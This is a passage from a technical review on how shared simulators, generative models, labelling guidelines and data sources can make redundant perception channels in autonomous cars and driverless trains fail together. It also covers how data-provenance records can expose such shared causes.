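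Adding more simulated images can make results worse. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (2026) compares 13 detectors and reports the best results with half as many simulated images as real ones, and worse results with equal numbers. The aim was the highest accuracy, whereas Burdorf and colleagues tried to use as few real images as possible. Neither study counted how often two detectors failed together.

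### Generated video

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveDreamer-RSI*, used a generative video model to add what a camera detector found difficult. Their system works in rounds:

1. It tests the detector on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, selects the 75 with the lowest scores and notes the weakest classes in each.
2. It finds 16 similar training clips for each selected scene.
3. An agent based on GPT-6 edits the first frame of each clip, for example by adding a motorcycle or rain. Another model locates each added object, and software fits a 3D box to it.
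4. The video model turns the edited frame into labelled video for six cameras, and the detector trains on the real and generated data together.

After three rounds, mean average precision rose from 39.8 with real data alone to 46.0 with about half as many generated frames as real ones added. Regenerating the existing training scenes without new objects used twice as many generated frames and reached only 41.9. Yao and colleagues did not train a detector on generated video alone.

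The gain may be smaller on new roads, because the same validation scenes determined both what to generate and the final score. Part of the gain may also come from longer training, because every detector made 24 passes through its training data and generated frames make each pass longer. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) doubled the training time of a detector trained only on real data, to match earlier studies that had trained on generated data first and then on real data. That detector scored 38.4, while five earlier generative methods had scored between 35.4 and 38.1. Their own method, which inserts 3D objects into recorded scenes, scored 38.7 with 420 edited samples.

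Zeng and colleagues used nuScenes both to train their generator and to make their 3D objects. They found that objects from the same dataset worked better because they matched the real images more closely. Using the same dataset helps a single detector but can weaken redundancy. If the lidar channel learns from nuScenes and the camera channel learns from video generated this way, both depend on the same recordings.

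General-purpose models can fill some of these gaps. The image editor that Yao and colleagues used, for example, can add weather that the original recordings lack. But a carmaker rarely knows what data such a model was trained on, and the suppliers of both channels may use the same model.

### Shared causes removed and added

| | Simulator | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared causes it can remove | Annotators' slips, and missing events that someone thinks of scripting | Missing combinations of objects, places and weather |
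| Shared causes it can add | The same 3D models, rendering faults, scripted behaviour and errors in exported labels | Gaps in the generator's training data, visual artefacts, and boxes that don't match the image |

Simulation can also remove some bad labelling rules. A simulator attaches the label to the 3D model, so a human figure remains a pedestrian when it kneels. However, the software that exports the data can reintroduce such rules. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a network to plan a car's path in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. They gave it only moving pedestrians, because otherwise the car would wait for a pedestrian who was scripted to wait for the car. That rule would have removed a motionless kneeling driver from the network's input.

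Simulated labels can also be wrong. *Synth It Like KITTI* (Marcus, Vogel and colleagues, 2025) describes CARLA vehicles whose boxes are the wrong size, and parked cars built into the maps that have no box unless the developer adds one. These systematic errors reach every channel trained on the exported data. Marcus and colleagues also shrank CARLA's boxes to imitate how KITTI's annotators drew theirs, which carried a human labelling convention into the simulated data. They found this step crucial for precise detection on real data.

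Generated labels fail in a different way, because the model may not draw what the label describes. Yao and colleagues tested an agent that planned all its edits without seeing the results. Of 1,248 insertions, the system accepted 117 that had not changed the image, each of which could leave a box around an object that wasn't there. Letting the agent see each result and try again reduced such errors.

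### One simulator for every channel

If both channels train in one simulator, they learn from the same 3D models. *UnrealEvent* (2026) describes a simulated dataset for event cameras, which record changes in brightness. All its pedestrians came from one 3D model and its vehicles from six. A detector trained on it missed roughly 90% of pedestrians and 87% of vehicles in real recordings. These rates are similar despite the different numbers of models, so the lack of variety can't explain most of the misses. But after further training on real data, vehicle detection recovered much more than pedestrian detection, which the paper attributes to the single pedestrian model.

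Training data that varies in ways one sensor detects may look nearly uniform to another. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) created many pedestrians from one body by giving it different generated faces. This changes the camera image, but lidar mainly measures shape, so a lidar network trained on these figures would get almost the same body every time.

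Networks can also learn the simulator's scripts. Gerstenecker and colleagues moved objects in simulated scenes and watched how a planner's path changed. The planner steered around a construction site even after they moved it to the opposite lane. It reacted to the traffic cones but ignored the large warning sign, and when they removed the cones, it planned a path straight through the sign. In another script, where a parked car pulls out in front of the vehicle, the planner braked before the car had moved, apparently because it recognised the arrangement of parked cars. The script times the car's start according to the vehicle's speed, so braking early delayed the car, and the planner then accelerated into a collision.

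The planner received a list of objects instead of images, so rendering faults did not cause these errors. A camera channel and a lidar channel trained on the same scripts could learn the same shortcuts despite their different sensors.

Separate teams using one simulator can also end up with similar systems. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) identifies two biases in nearly all the leading systems developed for the CARLA driving simulator. One was a strong tendency to steer back towards the next target point on the route. The teams may have borrowed designs from one another, so the simulator may not be the only cause.

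Visual artefacts are sometimes easier to deal with. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) reports that visible edges around objects pasted into photographs made detectors much less accurate. Producing the same scene several times with different edge blending stopped the edges from being a useful clue. This works only for artefacts the developer has noticed.

### Testing in the training simulator

When the same simulator is used for training and testing, the tests can miss its faults. In CARLA's standard lidar, rays stop at car windows, while real laser pulses often pass through glass. A lidar network trained on these point clouds may learn that windows block laser pulses, and a test in CARLA would not expose the mistake. Marcus and colleagues had to write a modified lidar and replace the vehicles' collision models to correct the simulation.

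Planners also score higher on maps they were trained on. The planner from Gerstenecker and colleagues scored 28.6 on CARLA's official validation routes when its training data included the town where the routes lie, and 13.4 when it didn't. Leaving out the town may also have made the training data less varied, which could account for some of the difference.

*How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) shows that simulated test data can favour the wrong detector. When about half the test data was simulated, detectors trained on balanced mixtures of real and simulated data did best, and one trained mostly on real data did much worse. When all the test data was real, accuracy rose more steadily with the share of real training data.

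Testing in a second simulator can reveal some of these problems. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran one lane-keeping system on the same road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. Only 47% of the failures they found by searching in a single simulator recurred in all three, compared with 70% when they searched in two at once. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) reports similar disagreements between two industrial simulators.

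Agreement between two simulators is weak evidence that a system is safe, because both may omit the same case, such as a kneeling person. A failure that occurs in only one simulator may be real if that simulator is the more accurate of the two.

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 says developers should validate simulation tools before relying on them and check the simulated models with real-world tests. These checks matter for clause 10.2.4, which advises using simulation to demonstrate freedom from common-cause failures. If both channels were trained in the simulator used for that demonstration, its faults affect the channels and the evidence.

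### A different simulator for each channel

No published study appears to have trained redundant driving channels in different simulators and counted their joint failures. The closest evidence from driving comes from *RealDriveSim* (2025), which compares detectors trained on four simulated datasets and tested on real Cityscapes images. The table shows average precision for five of the eight classes.

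| Training data | Person | Rider | Train | Bicycle | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 5.7 |
| VIPER | 27.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 |
| Synscapes | 61.6 | 59.3 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.9 |
| RealDriveSim | 56.4 | 67.4 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 17.7 |

If a developer trained one channel on SHIFT and the other on VIPER, neither channel would detect riders or trains. Pairing SHIFT with Synscapes would avoid this, although all four detectors are poor at trucks. Scores of exactly zero probably mean that a dataset has no usable label for the class. The scores don't show whether two detectors miss the same objects.

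Studies outside driving suggest some benefit from using several sources. *Mitigating Simulator Dependence in AI Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization* (2026), a cosmology paper, reports that networks trained on data from several simulators generally made smaller errors on simulators they had not trained on, but not on the simulator that differed most from the others. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) reports that averaging predictors trained on data from separate generative models gave better results than using one, and came close to a predictor trained on the original real data. It argues that the generators are unlikely to make the same mistakes. That is plausible for chance errors in training, but generators that learn from the same recordings also share the gaps in them.

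Training only one of two models on generated data may do little to make their errors differ. *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes training a small language model on extra generated examples so that its errors would differ from a large model's. Disagreement between the two rose only from 28.9% to 30.1%. The large model had generated the examples, which may have limited the effect.

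### Simulated scenes for one channel only

Simulation is most valuable for scenes that no shared dataset contains. *Augmented Reality based Simulated Data (ARSim) with multi-view consistency* (2024) describes simulated models of 36 pedestrians, 74 kinds of close-range hazard and three types of parking lock, each locked and unlocked. A developer could script a thousand kneeling drivers in the same way and train only the camera channel on them.

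The earlier example, with kneeling people in place of wheelchair users, can show how this compares with other ways of using simulated data. Without simulated data, both channels miss all kneeling people, who appear in 100 of every million inputs, and each channel fails independently on 1 in 1,000 of the rest. After training on simulated scenes, a channel detects 80% of kneeling people, but an artefact of the simulator makes it fail on another 200 inputs per million. If both channels use the same simulator, they miss the same 20% of kneeling people.

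| Use of simulated scenes | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| Neither channel | 101 |
| Camera channel only | 21 |
| Both channels, same simulator | 221 |
| Both channels, different simulators with independent errors | 5 |

Training only one channel on the simulated scenes removes about four fifths of the joint failures, because the lidar channel does not learn the artefact. Training both in the same simulator more than doubles them. Even without the artefact, the second channel would add nothing here, because it would detect only people whom the camera channel already detects. Using a separate simulator for each channel gives the best result, but only if the simulators' errors are independent. The 80% is also an assumption, because none of the studies above measured how well training on simulated kneeling people prepares a network to detect real ones.

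Some results suggest that the gap between simulated and real data can be small. *UniSim* (2023) describes a simulator built from recorded drives, and a detector trained only on its output did better on real data than one trained on real recordings. However, such a simulator starts from the streets and people that the test cars recorded.

Wrong labels in the real data can also defeat the plan. If the annotation guideline excludes kneeling people, the camera network is trained on real kneeling people labelled as background and simulated ones labelled as pedestrians. It can fit both sets of labels by learning to tell simulated images from real ones, and would then still miss the kneeling driver on the road. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) describes a similar shortcut in image classifiers. In its example, most real photographs of land birds show them on land, so a developer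 adds generated pictures of land birds on water. A classifier can then learn to associate water with land birds in generated pictures but still with water birds in real ones.

Their remedy is to train the network first on a balanced set of generated images and then on real ones, so that it never sees both at once. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 20% compared with earlier methods. This training method would not be enough for the kneeling driver, because the second stage would teach the wrong rule again. The developer also has to correct the real labels, or at least exclude the mislabelled parts of the images from training.

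To test whether the simulated scenes have worked, the developer can record volunteers kneeling beside cars on a closed track, in varied clothing and light, and run both channels on the recordings. If the camera network detects the simulated figures but misses the volunteers, it has learned to recognise the simulator's 3D models rather than kneeling people in general.

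## Data records as evidence of independence in a train obstacle detector

An analyst who has no records of where each channel's data came from may not notice that the same simulator, teacher model or guideline has influenced two channels. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), a risk assessment of a driverless freight train, shows what can go wrong without such records. It estimates how often a camera-based detector would miss an obstacle in front of a train running at up to 120 km/h.

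### The detector and its hazard rate

The detector has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses conventional image processing, with hand-written rules, and the other uses a neural network. Gleirscher and colleagues also allow a module to have two differently trained networks. A module reports an obstacle if either channel finds one, and the train brakes unless all three modules agree. Barring faults in the hardware or voters, an obstacle therefore goes unreported only if all six channels miss it.

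The two channels in a module use different cameras and run on separate processor boards, with separate power supplies and wiring. No communication link connects them.

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the channels fail independently, a module misses 0.04², or 0.16%, and all three modules miss 0.0016³. The train meets an obstacle or degraded visibility twice a day, so the hazard rate is

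2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is about 290 times lower than the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, but a shared defect can eliminate that margin. Suppose 1 in 1,000 obstacles is a track worker kneeling between the rails, and training has left all six channels unable to detect kneeling people. The hazard rate is then at least 2/24 × 0.001, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the tolerable rate. To stay within the limit, the share of obstacles that all six channels always miss must be below about 1.2 in a million.

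### The statistical test of independence

Gleirscher and colleagues name adverse weather, such as fog, snow or a sandstorm, as the remaining common cause that designers can't avoid. They expect at least one channel to notice that its images have become unusable and to trigger an emergency stop. Otherwise, they argue, the channels' failures could depend on each other only if both evaluate images in a similar way. They propose a test for this:

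1. Run both channels on the same sequence of images.
2. For each image, use an explanation method to find the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer.
3. Apply a chi-squared test, a standard test of whether two variables are independent, to the two sets of pixel patterns.
4. If the patterns are dependent, retrain the network on different data or change its structure.

If the patterns pass the test, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels miss obstacles independently, so their failure probabilities can be multiplied. This doesn't follow, because channels that rely on different pixels can still miss the same obstacle. One might report a clear track because of the edges of the rails and the other because of the texture of the gravel, and both would miss the same kneeling worker. Two accurate channels could also fail the test even if their rare mistakes were independent,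 because both should rely on the pixels that show the obstacle.

The test is also hard to carry out as described. A patch of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many for a tester to count how often each pair occurs. The tester would have to group the patterns first, and Gleirscher and colleagues do not say how.

### Training data and labels in the assessment

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on the choice of training and validation data, but they don't discuss who labels the images, which guideline the labellers follow, or whether two networks may share labels. Testers check both channels with images from one large database of obstacles on tracks.

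The images that the network recognises as obstacles are first divided into groups that it treats alike. Random images are then drawn from the database until every group has appeared at least once, and drawing continues long enough to find any further type of obstacle that the network misses. For a type that makes up 1 in 1,000 images in the database, about 3,000 draws give a 95% chance of finding it. But the draws will never find a kneeling worker if whoever compiled the database did not count kneeling workers as obstacles.

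The statement about weather is therefore not justified if the channels share labels. Two networks trained on labels that follow the same wrong guideline can both miss the worker on a clear day, and the database may not reveal the error. The statement is more plausible when one channel uses conventional image processing, because a hand-written rule could flag anything that interrupts the line of the rails. Even then, programmers might adjust the rule until it matches the same faulty labels.

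Another reason for caution is that, according to Gleirscher and colleagues, the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. They therefore propose certification under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that also covers failures caused by imperfect machine learning.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), another railway study, puts more emphasis on labels. It describes a method for constructing safety arguments and applies it to a track detector for a driverless regional train. It lists inaccurate labels, problems with synthetic data and a lack of robustness as three especially critical concerns. For each concern, developers derive verifiable requirements and collect evidence that the system meets them. They could treat a label source shared by two channels in the same way.

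### Data histories as graphs

An analyst can draw a channel's data history as a graph. Each node is something that influenced the trained network, such as a dataset, a version of its labels, a guideline, a labelling tool, a teacher model, a vendor or a set of recordings. An arrow leads from each node to whatever it helped produce. The ancestors of a network are all the nodes from which a path of arrows leads to it. For networks A and B, the candidates for a common cause are

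ancestors(A) ∩ ancestors(B),

the nodes that appear in both histories. To find them, the analyst starts from each trained network and lists its direct inputs, then the inputs of those inputs, until the records end. The analyst should mark every point where the records end without naming a source, because an unknown ancestor may be a shared one.

In *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) recommend many of the records this requires. The group included engineers from the French railway company SNCF and from aviation and car suppliers. They recommend that developers be able to trace data to its parent data and every transformation applied to it, and to restore any data used for training or testing. Developers should also justify each change to a dataset and log both the change and who made it. The annotation procedure should explain how to handle ambiguous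 cases, so an analyst could look there for a rule about kneeling workers.

In a large example from language models, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used AI agents to read the documentation of 83 popular text datasets and trace their sources. The resulting graph has 430 datasets and 971 links. In one dataset, open-instruct-v1, 46% of the examples were redundant because it included the same source by more than one route. Another, Caco-1.3M, contained 38% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. These problems had come in indirectly, through two other datasets.

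Both findings have equivalents in a redundant system. Two training sets with different names can contain the same labelled images, and test images can reach the training data through an intermediate dataset. Tracing sources can also reveal links that comparing the data would miss. If a contractor crops, recolours or relabels images from another dataset, software that searches for identical files won't match them to the originals, but a record of the changes still links them.

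### A two-channel example

Suppose one module contains two networks. Network A learned from recordings of northern railway lines, which a contractor called Alder labelled. Network B learned from recordings of southern lines, which another contractor, Birch, labelled. If a safety argument listed only the datasets and contractors, the networks would appear to have nothing in common. The table shows what an analyst might find by tracing the data further back.

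| Shared ancestor | Defect it could pass to both networks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle definition, because Birch's guideline began as a translation of Alder's | Neither dataset labels kneeling workers | Correct both guidelines against the safety requirement and relabel the affected people |
| Teacher model, which Alder used for pre-labelling and whose labels trained Birch's own teacher | Both datasets leave out half-hidden animals | Have people label one network's data without proposals |
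| Default setting in the labelling tool, which deletes boxes narrower than 20 pixels | Both datasets lack distant obstacles | Change the setting and restore the deleted boxes |
| Pretrained network from which both networks started | Both overlook the same low-contrast shapes | Start one network from different weights and compare joint failures |
| Test train, which recorded both regions only by day | Neither dataset shows obstacles at night | Make targeted recordings at night |

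The verification database needs the same check. If its labels follow Alder's guideline, they share a source with both networks, and testing against them can miss the defect, as in the stop-sign example.

A shared source is only a possible common cause of failure. The pretrained network might improve both channels without causing any shared failures, and replacing it could make one of them worse. The analyst therefore has to look for the defect itself, for example by searching both datasets for unlabelled kneeling people.

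It also matters which channels share a defect. Suppose only networks A and B learned to ignore kneeling workers, who again make up 1 in 1,000 obstacles, while the other two modules still detect them at the usual rate. The module with A and B then misses about 0.26% of obstacles instead of 0.16%, and the hazard rate rises from 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, still far below the tolerable rate. If all six channels share the defect, the hazard rate is at least 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. An analyst with little time should therefore look first for ancestors common to all three modules. Comparing only the two channels within each module would not identify them.

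### Record formats

Several formats exist for describing datasets, but most have no specific place for the labelling details in the table above.

| Format | What it can describe | Weakness for comparing two histories |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance | People have to read and compare the answers |
| Data Provenance Card | The sources, creators and licences of many text datasets in a form that software can search | No fields for guidelines, annotators or labelling tools |
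| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Measures and processes for data quality, including how to organise labelling | No common file format for a data history |
| SPDX 3.0 dataset profile | A dataset's origin, collection, processing, sensors and known biases | No fields for guidelines, annotators or labelling tools |

Gebru and colleagues first proposed datasheets in 2018. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, note that datasheets describe individual datasets and are hard to combine when a model learns from many. They therefore introduced the Data Provenance Card. Software generates these cards, and developers can combine them as collections grow. The cards are easier to compare than datasheets but have less room to explain a labelling rule.

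SPDX is an open format for listing the components of software and AI systems. Version 3.0.1 has 13 properties specific to datasets (SPDX, 2024). Seven are free text, and only the type of data is compulsory. The record must also list exactly one originator for each dataset, so if a railway recorded the images and a contractor labelled them, one of the two must be listed elsewhere in the record. According to SPDX's *Dataset*, the dataset profile's own conformance rules require only two statements about the licence, so a record can conform fully without mentioning labels.

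A developer can work around this because SPDX can describe any file, including a guideline, and link it to whatever came from it through a relationship called "ancestorOf". SPDX also allows an explicit statement that an item has no descendants, which is more informative than an empty field. But if Alder and Birch each record guidelines in their own way, software may not recognise that two entries refer to the same document. The developer should therefore prescribe one scheme for both in the contract terms on annotation records.

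The next version of SPDX may make this easier. SPDX (2026) published a first release candidate of version 3.1 for testing in January. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the draft adds a safety profile for documents required by standards such as ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, increases the number of relationship types from 59 to 76, and treats records as a connected graph covering a whole supply chain.

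### Missing and wrong records

Audits by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and legal experts, show that even simple information about a dataset is often missing. Mahari and colleagues examined 1,858 text datasets and compared their licences with the entries on three websites.

| Website | Licence missing | Licence listed as too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
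| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

The share without a licence fell to 30% after a manual search, so much of the information existed but had not reached the websites. Some contributors had apparently mistaken the accompanying code's licence for one covering the data. Mahari and colleagues also found that the original sources were often lost or poorly known after several rounds of repackaging. Volunteers had to search about 500 academic papers to recover them.

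A second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered 3,916 datasets. For more than 55% of the content, the dataset's licence didn't match the restrictions of its sources. Only 21% of the text by volume had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% came from datasets with at least one source that restricted commercial use. A restriction can thus disappear from the records as data passes from one dataset to the next, and a note about an unusual labelling rule could disappear in the same way.

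Records of which models were derived from others are also incomplete. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found 35,101 parent–child pairs of models in declared records, about a quarter of the 141,669 it found after software predicted the missing information. Some predictions may be wrong, but an analyst could use them to decide which suppliers to ask about a shared pretrained network.

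These studies examined public data and models, mostly for language, so their percentages don't apply directly to railway images. A carmaker or railway can demand better records from its suppliers, but even a few gaps can hide a shared source when an analyst compares the records of two networks. Suppose both networks trace back to the same guideline through three links each, and each link has a 70% chance of being on record, independently of the others. The analyst needs all six links to see that the guideline is shared, and the chance of having them is 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

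The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to document where their training data came from and how they labelled it. For trains and cars, however, the Act leaves most of its detailed requirements to future rules under existing railway and vehicle law. Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Such a summary could show that two teacher models learned from the same collection, but probably not that their annotators followed the same guideline.

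### Dependence that records can't show

Complete records can still miss unwritten conventions. A supervisor who moves from Alder to Birch may tell the new team to leave kneeling workers unlabelled, as the old team did. Neither guideline contains this rule, so the graph has no node for it. Staff lists might show that the supervisor moved, but they would not show the instruction.

The records may also omit images copied from one network's dataset to the other's. An engineer short of night scenes, for example, might add 5,000 labelled images from network A's dataset to B's without logging it. Li and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their agents can't recover a source that a dataset's creators left out or concealed. File fingerprints, which Cappi and colleagues recommend for detecting unwanted changes, would also expose exact copies. If the engineer cropped or compressed the images first,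 the developer would need software that searches for similar pictures.

Networks with no known shared ancestor can still fail together, as the separately written programs in the Knight–Leveson experiment did. An empty list of shared ancestors therefore doesn't justify multiplying 0.04 by 0.04. The developer still has to count joint failures on correctly labelled scenes, and only a very large test can establish that the correlation is very low.

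The comparison also goes out of date. If Birch updates its teacher model or the developer retrains network B on new deliveries, the networks can acquire a new shared ancestor. The analyst therefore has to repeat the comparison for every new version of either network.
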